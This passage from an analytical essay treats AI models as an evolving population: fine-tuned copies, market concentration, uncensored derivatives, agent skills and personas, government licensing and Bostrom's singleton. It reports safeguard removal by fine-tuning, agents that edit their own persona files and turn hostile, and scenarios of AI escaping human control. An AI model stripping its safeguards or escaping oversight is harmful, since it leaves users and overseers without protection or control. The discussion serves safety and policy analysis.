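But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more like each other than like the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, because each copy would depart from the parent in its own way. So the copies must tend to change in the same direction. For example, if ten people use the same fine-tuning software that replaces the parent's handwritten description with a standard template, the ten copies will match each other better than they match the parent.

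| Trait | Usual change from parent to offspring | Size or frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | From restrictive or commercial to permissive | Changes in 15% of cases |
| Languages | From many to a few, usually including English | Not given as a single figure |
| Description | Shorter and more often automatic | About half the parent's length |
| Task | From basic processing of text or sound towards classification and other later uses | Changes in 23% of cases |

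The licence trend shows that a developer may have little control over a model after release. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires people to pass the terms on with any modified copy. But when a model derived from Gemma has a different licence, it is most often one of two standard licences without these restrictions.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that environmental pressures, such as demand for products in English, cause these trends. In Price's equation, though, a change between parent and offspring belongs to the transmission term. The selection term would measure whether models with permissive licences or short descriptions have more offspring, which the trends don't show. The trends also concern what people write about models, which may differ from what the models do. For example, a copy whose record lists only English may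 still answer in French.

### Which originals people copy

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Only 2,875 models, about a third of one per cent, received half of all downloads on the site. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 per cent of downloads. Their share then fell sharply as hobbyists and online communities adapted image generators, but concentration rose again in 2025, mainly because of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

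The choice of parent models has also become more concentrated. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and the fine-tuned copies and adapters that people made from them. Qwen's share of new descendants rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's Llama peaked at 44 per cent and fell to 11 per cent, while Google's Gemma stayed at about 10 per cent.

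Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular families that would be just as concentrated, which is about two for the shares in February 2026. Open models, like Holstein cattle, form a huge population with very few effective parents. By this measure, open models have fewer important origins than there are frontier developers, which supports the premise that the reply was meant to undermine.

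At the same time, Qwen's rise is a clear case of selection. Thousands of people chose a parent model for their own purposes, and their choices replaced the dominant family in about two years. Drift can't explain a change of that size across so many separate choices. They probably selected for convenience. Lambert and Brand attribute Qwen's lead to its many models of different sizes, especially small ones, and about three-quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than ten billion weights.

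Ranking open models by tokens processed instead of downloads gives a different leader. In January 2026, DeepSeek processed the largest share of open-model tokens, 31 per cent, on OpenRouter, a service that runs models for customers. Downloads are a rough guide to what people use because they include automatic ones from nightly software tests.

### Copies without safeguards

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even if the new training data contains nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers don't know this has happened to their models (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). Someone who trains a model to answer tax questions could therefore release a less safe model by accident.

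It is hard to say how often this happens. Fraser and colleagues found that the results of a safety test varied surprisingly widely when they made seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure. Testing one copy once is therefore weak evidence about other copies, even those made from the same original.

Other people remove safeguards deliberately. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models with safeguards removed, uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Mergers and datasets brought the total to 12,360 entries, or roughly 0.6 per cent of a site with about two million models. The study searched by keyword and had an AI model sort the results without checking the sorting against human judgement, so the true share could be quite different.

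These models meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary, repackaged copies answer as readily as the originals, and some models spread much further than others. One producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies, an average of about nine each. But how far a model spreads seems to have little to do with how it behaves. In the study, 30 per cent of the 1,643 applications use one family, mainly because a popular download service includes it by default. A modified copy of that model inherits its weights but not its default place in the service.

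Deleting the original upload of a model does little to remove it once other people have copies. After 10a Labs had collected its data, an account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of those models remain in circulation. The models survived without evolving any resistance to deletion, because people had already stored copies elsewhere.

Producers have also been making new variants of this kind faster since November 2025, when someone released a tool that automates the work. The rate rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

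### What a developer can leave out

Developers have more influence over what a model knows at release. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement.

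Leaving material out of the training data should have a more lasting effect than teaching a model to refuse. A user who removes a refusal gets access to knowledge the model already has. If the knowledge is missing, the user has to find suitable data and train the model on it. Every copy starts with the same gap, so one decision by Moonshot affects all of Kimi's descendants until someone fills that gap. Because there are few original families, a developer can steer many models this way.

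The remaining 81 per cent shows the limit of the method. A model that is good at finding faults in software can also use that skill to attack software, and Moonshot could hardly remove the skill without making Kimi worse at programming. The company accepted a lower score on one test, but the model it released was still far better at hacking than its previous one.

### Skills and instruction files

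People can also alter what an agent does without changing its weights. An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the prompts, tools and control software around the model. Much of the harness is ordinary text, so anyone can copy and edit it.

One common component is the agent skill, a file of instructions that a coding agent loads when it needs them. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) reports that one marketplace listed more than two million skills, four times as many as six months earlier. Skills have no version numbers or records of where they came from, so people reuse them by copying the files and sometimes editing them. In the *GitSkills* (2026) collection, 50.5 per cent of the files were exact copies of another file.

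Skills therefore vary, and their contents are copied almost perfectly, but it is less clear whether those contents determine which skills spread. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the edit histories of skill files on the code-sharing site GitHub to reconstruct who had copied from whom in 2,193,119 adoptions. Seddik then built a model that predicts which repositories (project folders) others will copy from. Reviewing the 100 repositories it ranked highest would have prevented 14.9 per cent of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5 per cent for the 100 repositories with the most stars, which users award to projects they like.

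How far a skill spreads depends heavily on where it is stored, and popularity is a poor guide to its location. A dangerous skill in a repository that is often copied could spread further than a better one stored elsewhere.

Instruction files, which tell an agent about a particular project, are an even weaker case of selection for usefulness. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) summarises earlier research on them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 2,303 such files changed mostly through frequent small additions. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files generally didn't help agents complete more tasks but did raise the cost of running the model by more than 20 per cent. Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept the model fixed and compared 35 successive versions of a harness. Token use per task rose by more than 70 per cent, but the share of problems solved didn't increase significantly.

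If users kept only the instructions that worked, such costs should fall over time. But *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study by Chakrabarti, who found that instructions tend to pile up in one type of file and called this "catastrophic remembering". One explanation is that adding an instruction is easy, while deleting one requires knowing why it was there. Recording the reason for each instruction made it easier to remove later. Sun and colleagues report that another type of file mostly stays as its author first wrote it, so it hardly evolves.

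Selection on harnesses can work well when someone measures the results. *DarwinX* keeps a population of harnesses for a fixed model and accepts a new variant only if it can do something extra without getting worse at anything else. This improved results on several tests. Like the self-modifying coding agents described earlier, it is a breeding programme, because people set the tests.

### Personas that spread

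Many agents on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other, have a file called SOUL.md that defines their personality. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), earlier research found that an agent's behaviour depends mostly on this file and little on how other agents respond. An agent can edit the file itself if its owner allows it, and some agents that did so gradually changed personality or became hostile.

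Studies of Moltbook disagree about how much agents influence each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents ignored feedback and didn't adapt to the agents they talked to, and that no agent stayed influential for long. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and then moved away from their stated personas. They also adopted the habits of the communities they posted in.

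Even if *MoltNet* is right, a change in an agent's behaviour in response to upvotes is closer to learning than to natural selection. Selection among Moltbook's agents would require the change to enter a file or memory that someone copies, and agents with the change to be copied more often because of it. Self-editing makes it possible for the change to enter such a file or memory, but the findings about upvotes don't establish that agents with the change are copied more often.

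Ideas that cause agents to repeat them come closer to meeting all three conditions. *Mind Viruses* (2026) evolved texts that spread between agents. Agents that picked them up talked about resonance and frequencies, described themselves as carriers of a persistent consciousness, or predicted a great convergence. These themes often had little to do with the message the text was meant to spread. However, they were already in the starting prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that selection would produce them whatever the starting prompts were. The experiment also took place in a laboratory, and such texts may spread much less easily on Moltbook if its agents do ignore each other.

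People also pass similar material around. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes online communities whose members believe that AI is sentient or use it to develop theories about themselves. Their writings increasingly share the same imagery, especially the spiral. Users could be copying it from one another, with the most appealing versions spreading furthest. But users who never met may also have received it from the same few models, which give similar answers to many open-ended requests. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need dated records of who copied which prompt, like those Seddik reconstructed for skills.

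### Are many breeders still breeders?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see populations like these as a serious problem for the comparison with domestic animals. In a passage of *Evolvable AI* that Boudry quotes, they object that their critics largely presume central control. With open weights and agent templates, copying is easy, and "many selectors (users, hobbyists, competitors) shape fitness". They think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Selection also continues after a developer has finished a model. A company may breed a docile model, but a social media platform may then select versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may select versions good at attacking computers.

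Boudry answers that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Thousands of people created medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, through "countless individual (and often unconscious) decisions". He argues that differences in breeders' tastes make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one harmful type. Bad people may breed bad AIs, but he blames the harm on their intentions, as he would blame tobacco companies for making cigarettes addictive. An article on Human Progress makes the same point about pit bulls, which people bred to be aggressive towards other animals.

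Models without safeguards fit Boudry's account, since someone wanted each of them to answer dangerous questions. The trends on Hugging Face fit it less well. Thousands of people changed licences and descriptions in the same direction without coordinating, probably because they had similar incentives and used the same software. A large number of breeders may therefore still have similar preferences. Boudry also concedes something to his opponents by using the word "unconscious", because breeders can't select against a trait they haven't noticed.

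His argument about convergence also leaves out a risk that comes from variety. If each of 1,000 people who modify a model has a 1 per cent chance of producing something very dangerous, and their choices are independent, at least one of them will almost certainly do so. Variety therefore makes it more likely that some AI will be dangerous, even though it makes it less likely that all of them will be. How much this matters depends on how much damage a single variant can do and whether it can copy itself.

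However, control over these populations is less scattered than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. At least 1,055 people or groups produced the models in the 10a Labs study, but three redistributors made 52 per cent of the repackaged copies. Much of the spread of risky skills also passes through a limited number of repositories. If a website's operators wanted to act as breeders, they could start with a manageable number of redistributors and repositories, although they could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

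In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues don't answer the point about many breeders. Besides the arguments about rare failures, deception and self-copying, they appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a threat of serious or irreversible damage justifies cost-effective measures even without full scientific certainty. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they conclude that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

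That conclusion goes further than the principle they quote, which covers only cost-effective measures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution has often done harm, for example when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of coal and other fossil fuels. He is more sympathetic to a narrower rule, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts, for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

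How much a restriction would sacrifice explains their disagreement better than the principle itself does. Both sides support banning the release of agents that copy themselves, which would sacrifice little. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors also want centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Taken literally, this would rule out publishing weights at all, and would sacrifice everything useful that people do with open models.

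Boudry himself expects some AI to escape human control eventually, by accident or through malice. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which docile AIs help to hunt down the wild ones. He adds that parasites rarely kill off their hosts. He admits that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but argues that those animals were no match for humans, while escaped AIs would face capable opponents. The lag between open models and the frontier supports his argument, provided that the escaped AI is a copy of an open model and the defenders can use the best closed ones.

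### Rules for populations of agents

To support their proposed assessment, Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, mergers and reward models. Someone investigating a harmful trait could then trace it to its origin and find that origin's other descendants. Seddik had to reconstruct such a record for skills after the fact.

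They also propose conditions for release. An agent must not be able to rent its own cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and it must pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar situations. Each variant must carry a digital signature that the developer can revoke, and an independent system must log risky actions.

These conditions would interrupt evolution at specific points. An agent can't multiply without access to computers, and revoking a variant's signature removes that variant from every system that checks signatures. But someone running open weights at home can skip the check. Signatures would work best where agents need a valuable service, such as a bank or a cloud provider, that could refuse unsigned agents.

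Although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, their proposals are mostly prohibitions and requirements without numbers. They don't say how often a prompt must survive copying before it counts as heritable, or how unequal copying must be before it counts as selection. A regulator could get such figures from the skills data by measuring what fraction of skills people copy unchanged, and whether skills that request more permissions spread faster than similar ones from the same repositories.

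### What reaches the frontier

Modified copies of open models have little influence on frontier design. They start from models that trail the leaders by months, and many are small. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, according to Longpre and colleagues. When a developer trains a new original, people start modifying that one, and adaptations of the old model don't automatically carry over. Those adaptations affect the new model's design only if the developer examines them.

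The objection therefore still holds for frontier models, despite the first part of the reply. But the copies may still be harmful, because a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to help with fraud. 10a Labs classed 25 per cent of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious.

Skills and personas are a stronger reply because the lag doesn't apply to them. Claude Code and Codex run on their developers' own models, so a copied skill can change a frontier system's behaviour on the day someone installs it. If selection among skills became intense, having few model families and steering their weights carefully would not prevent it. So far, the evidence shows a lot of copying but much less selection for any particular trait.

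Text can also influence later models if developers collect it as training data. In 2024, academics invented an eye disease and described it in two obviously bogus papers. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* reports that chatbots later told people who asked for medical information that the disease was real. Two papers were enough to cause this, though the chatbots may have picked them up through web search rather than training.

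Personas may spread the same way. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had the codename Sydney in early 2023, and both its instructions and people's accounts of it circulated online. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collects 4,536 stories by 12 models to help researchers trace the persona. Each model wrote some stories with the chatbot's original system prompt, some with an empty one and some with only "You are Sydney". If a model given just the name writes like the old chatbot, it must have learned the persona from its training data.

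A persona that got people to write about it could gain descendants this way even if no developer chose to continue it. Developers can filter their training data, as Moonshot did for cyberattacks, but they first have to know what to look for.

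## Whether the concentration will last

A few companies choose the training data for frontier models today, but the selection argument is about the coming decades. Two economists who study the industry revised their view of it after little more than a year. When OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) therefore described fierce competition, though they still saw reasons to expect more concentration later.

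### Pressure towards fewer developers

Developing a frontier model costs a great deal but each further use costs little, so a developer with many customers can spread the development cost over more sales than a small developer can. The same model can also correct code, plan holidays and answer medical questions, so one company can serve many markets.

Korinek and Vipra argue that as development costs rise, a market of a given size has room for fewer companies. A rough formula for the number that can break even is

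n = mR / F

Here R is the whole market's yearly revenue, m is the fraction left after the cost of running the models, and F is what each company must spend on development. If revenue is $100 billion, m is one half and each company spends $10 billion on development, the market has room for five companies. That number falls to two if development costs rise 3.5-fold while revenue doubles, but stays at five if both rise 3.5-fold.

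Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold each year. The table adds figures from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, its *Data Insights*, and its study of who uses AI chips. The last row comes from Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

| Item | Cost or trend |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train frontier language models | Up 5-fold a year since 2020 |
| Chip performance per dollar | Up 49% a year since 2023 |
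| A one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion to build, $0.9 billion a year to operate |
| Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure | $433 million in 2023, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026 | About $50 billion, roughly triple 2025 |
| Capital spending on AI by the largest cloud companies in 2026 | Nearly $700 billion |

Revenue has kept up so far. The combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI rose about 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, so by the formula the market gained room for more companies. But those two companies took most of the new revenue. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

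Estimates of training costs also disagree. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive known training run at each date and finds that the cost rose about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. At 3.5-fold growth a year, it would have risen about 65-fold. The chart relies on models whose costs outsiders can estimate, so it may miss the most expensive ones. But if a final training run costs only hundreds of millions of dollars, it is a small part of what the leaders spend on computing. A newcomer that could afford one would still need far more money for experiments and serving customers.

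Chip supply also limits what developers can buy, however much money they have. Memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip's parts together, limited production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, by one estimate from early 2024, and Korinek and Vipra report that the US Department of Justice was concerned about how Nvidia allocated them. In a shortage, a supplier can determine which developers grow by choosing whom to serve first.

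Data from users gives the leaders a smaller advantage. A company with more users learns more about what people ask for, but Korinek and Vipra don't think this is the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour firms that are behind if each additional batch adds much less than the last. Newcomers may have more trouble getting text from the web. By 2024, 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs, but a company that had collected the text earlier didn't face that obstacle.

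AI that speeds up its owner's research could concentrate the industry far more. A developer with better in-house models makes faster progress on the next ones, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. The loop has probably started. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, although using more agents doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more research.

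The loop could make a leader dominant even if its lead stays the same number of months. Suppose a follower is always three months behind. If the leader's research ability doubles every year, the leader is 19 per cent more able than the follower. If it doubles every three months, the leader is twice as able, and if it doubles every month, eight times as able. So a steady lag is reassuring only while progress is steady. Progress has been steady so far by Epoch AI's index, which has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 without clearly accelerating.

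### Openings for newcomers

The falling cost of any given ability works against concentration. According to Epoch AI, the price of using a model of fixed quality fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier models of a year or less earlier. This lets many more companies offer last year's abilities, but it doesn't by itself get them to the frontier.

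A very rich newcomer can reach the frontier quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model had placed it among the top three developers on Chatbot Arena. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has the largest known AI data centre, with as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. But few people are as rich as Musk, and xAI could also train on data from his social network, X.

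The most likely newcomers are companies that already own chips. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power is probably not used for frontier AI. A cloud company could use some of its chips for a model of its own, or rent them to a new developer. Whether it can keep buying chips is less certain, because capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

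Governments can fund AI without expecting a profit. Vipra and Korinek's 2023 list of notable open models included two with public support. Falcon, from a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, beat Meta's first Llama model on some tests. BLOOM was trained by a large group of researchers on a French public supercomputer. Neither developer reached the frontier. Governments have since put more money into chips. The United States has allocated over $50 billion to its semiconductor industry, the European Union €43 billion, and China $47.5 billion through its latest fund. Each sum is roughly the price of a one-gigawatt data centre, so a large state could afford to support a frontier developer.

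Some companies add to the number of models by giving theirs away. Meta earns its money from advertising, so free copies of Llama did not reduce its main income. Meta had also started late, and Korinek and Vipra think that releasing the weights was the only way for its first model to matter, since nobody would have paid for a model so far below the frontier. Open release is therefore a good strategy for a company that is behind, but one that catches up has something to sell and less reason to keep publishing its weights.

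### Entries and exits since 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk founds xAI |
| 2023 | Google merges its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind |
| March 2024 | Microsoft hires Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff, and pays $650 million for a licence |
| 2024 | Amazon makes a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai |
| November 2024 | The 16 developers ahead of the original GPT-4 include several Chinese ones |
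| July 2026 | Moonshot and Z AI, both Chinese, are among the six developers with the highest-scoring models |
| December 2026 | Amazon publishes a model about six months behind the leader |

The largest developers have been durable. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic had the best models in November 2024, and all four were still at or near the frontier two years later. The companies that left were smaller, and richer companies absorbed their staff. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rising costs played an important part in these deals.

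When a company leaves in this way, its methods may survive. At Microsoft, Inflection's engineers could keep using whatever had worked, so the number of developers fell by one without a matching loss of ideas.

Counting company names also overstates how independent the developers are. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both invested in Anthropic and make competing models. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and later began developing its own models. In October 2024, OpenAI asked new investors not to fund its rivals.

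The record covers only three and a half years, all of them during a boom. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies competed at a loss for years until the losses became unsustainable and one or a few survived. They see an important difference in that people join a social network because others are on it, while a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. More companies might therefore survive in AI than did among social networks.

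### Governments decide who may release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the government helps choose those partners. Under one clause, the order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

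Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the controls led Anthropic to withdraw both models from the public until July 1. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. The controls apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and officials had no formal test or agreed threshold.

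On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as evidence that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials had cleared a broad release by July 8, and in early August they reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

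*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, also describes the result as a de facto licensing system, as does the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). According to Just Security, courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system without a law behind it. But the government may not need to compel companies. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose access to its market, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree to a request.

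When officials decide which models the public may use, they act as another breeder, and their standards may differ from those of developers and customers. If every American developer has to wait for the same review, none of them falls behind another by waiting, which could reduce competitive pressure.

A review can also protect existing companies from new ones. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for lawyers and secure test facilities more easily than a start-up can, and Vipra and Korinek warn that companies may shape regulation to suit themselves. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could hold back one company's model and clear a rival's because of a family investment. Developers would then compete for political favour, and whatever won it would spread.

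Restrictions may instead move development abroad. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Moonshot's latest model trailed Anthropic by 64 days. If a 30-day review delayed every American release but no Chinese ones, the public lead would shrink by nearly half. The delays wouldn't add up across releases, though, because developers can continue working on the next model during the review.

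Governments have much less control over open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, so export controls have to apply at other points. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only limited room to regulate such models. American licensing therefore falls most heavily on the few companies that already control their models, and it gives users who dislike the restrictions a reason to switch to open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

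### Bostrom's case for a single power

Several competing developers would remain under any of these arrangements, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even two competing powers may be too many. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers a future with AIs and "uploads", human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Competition might favour minds that hand over more and more of their functions to specialised programs, until nobody conscious is left. It might also favour conscious minds that do nothing except work. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but asks what could prevent them if they were the default.

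One possibility is to stop harmful variants from arising. Computers can check that every copy is exact, which would eliminate random mutations. But learning, upgrades and combining parts of existing minds could also produce new kinds of mind. Preventing all of those might require what Bostrom calls a "fossilized" society, one that bans experiments and never changes. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure and copy themselves as often as they could.

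The other possibility is to change which minds succeed. A government could tax minds for handing over mental functions and subsidise those that still enjoy friendship, art and play. Bostrom prefers this approach because it allows variety and still uses the efficient programs where they help most. He doubts that a free market would support minds that enjoy such things. Everyone might want them to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so people would spend their money on something else.

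However, a country that adopted this policy alone would grow more slowly than countries that cared only about output. Selection would then resume between countries instead of within them. Suppose two powers start out equal, and restraint makes one of them grow by 1 per cent less in each generation. After 300 generations, the restrained power is 5 per cent of its rival's size. That takes 60 years if each generation is a new model, with five a year, but less than a year if each generation is a copy made daily. A power that foresaw this might abandon the policy immediately.

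Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution. He uses the term for a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the top. A singleton would have no outside rivals to punish it for restraint. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers or even a widespread moral code that people enforced.

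If Bostrom is right, only a single controlling power, which he calls a singleton, would end selection between developers. With three developers instead of a hundred, the careful ones would still lose in the long run. But his argument applies only where restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage. He makes an exception for policies that also maximise a power's output, and safer flying, for example, helped airlines sell tickets. The long run may also be too long to matter if selection acts only on released models. And his definition of a singleton is broad enough to include an agreement among rival developers, provided it covers everyone able to build frontier AI and no member can secretly break it.

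### What a single power would cost

Customers know that a frontier model can usually admit when it doesn't know an answer, because Google released one that does. If OpenAI were the only developer, customers might mistake its models' frequent guessing for a limit of the technology. Similarly, Anthropic had its own figures to publish when it criticised OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity. A single developer would have no competitor with the knowledge and motive to find its mistakes.

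Its aims would be equally hard to challenge. Hendrycks warns against letting a few people set the objectives of AI, but his argument implies that natural selection is weakest when a single designer faces no competition. Removing the competition he fears would therefore give that designer the kind of power he warns against. Bostrom's singleton is an extreme case. To control evolution, it must be stable enough that no internal challenge can overturn its constitution, and that stability would also preserve any mistake in the constitution. Bostrom replies that a singleton could be minimal and leave most of life alone, but whether it would depends on who designs it.

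Vipra and Korinek describe a similar trade-off for ordinary companies. A developer with few rivals can take more time over safety and has more reason to care about harm to the whole industry. But if most of the economy depends on its model, one fault can cause failures everywhere at once. They suggest regulating such a company like a public utility, with standards for safety, reliability and access. The regulator would then do some of what competitors do now, though with less direct knowledge of how the model could be better.

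A single power would also still have to manage selection inside its borders. Candidate models would compete for release, and agents and their instructions would compete for use. Bostrom accepts this, and expects a singleton to need internal taxes and bans on the most dangerous kinds of agent.

### When the lead changes hands

An industry can stay concentrated while its leader changes. When Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026, the effective number of companies, calculated from the Herfindahl index for the two of them, rose only from 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who followed only the index would not have known that the leader had changed. Epoch AI had projected in February that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year, but warned that such rapid growth often slows.

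The index also doesn't measure how hard companies have to compete. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI's supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration may rise because efficient firms are winning customers. In 2024 there were few leading AI developers, but their positions were insecure. The best model on Chatbot Arena would beat the fourth-ranked developer's best model only 58 per cent of the time, and many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this with Bertrand competition, a standard economic model in which two firms selling the same product are enough to push the price down to cost.

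The weak version of the objection therefore holds only if there are few developers and the leading ones are secure enough to turn down a profitable change. A developer that expects to keep its lead for ten years can exercise far more restraint than one that may lose it within months.

Not every change of leader is evidence of selection, since first place on a leaderboard may simply go to whoever released a model most recently. Anthropic briefly held first place on Chatbot Arena in March 2024, Google took it from OpenAI that August, and OpenAI soon regained it with an update. All four leading models that November were less than three months old. A shift in revenue is better evidence because it requires many customers to pay for the same choice.

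Turnover becomes natural selection when customers favour a trait and later models inherit it, either from the winner or through rivals who copy it. This can happen even if the number of leaders stays small. If the lead changed hands every two years, it would change 15 times in three decades, and many rounds of selection can make up for having few candidates, as in the breeding example. Under a lasting monopoly, one company's intentions would mostly determine the design of AI, but if a few leaders kept replacing one another, customers' choices could shape much of it over decades.
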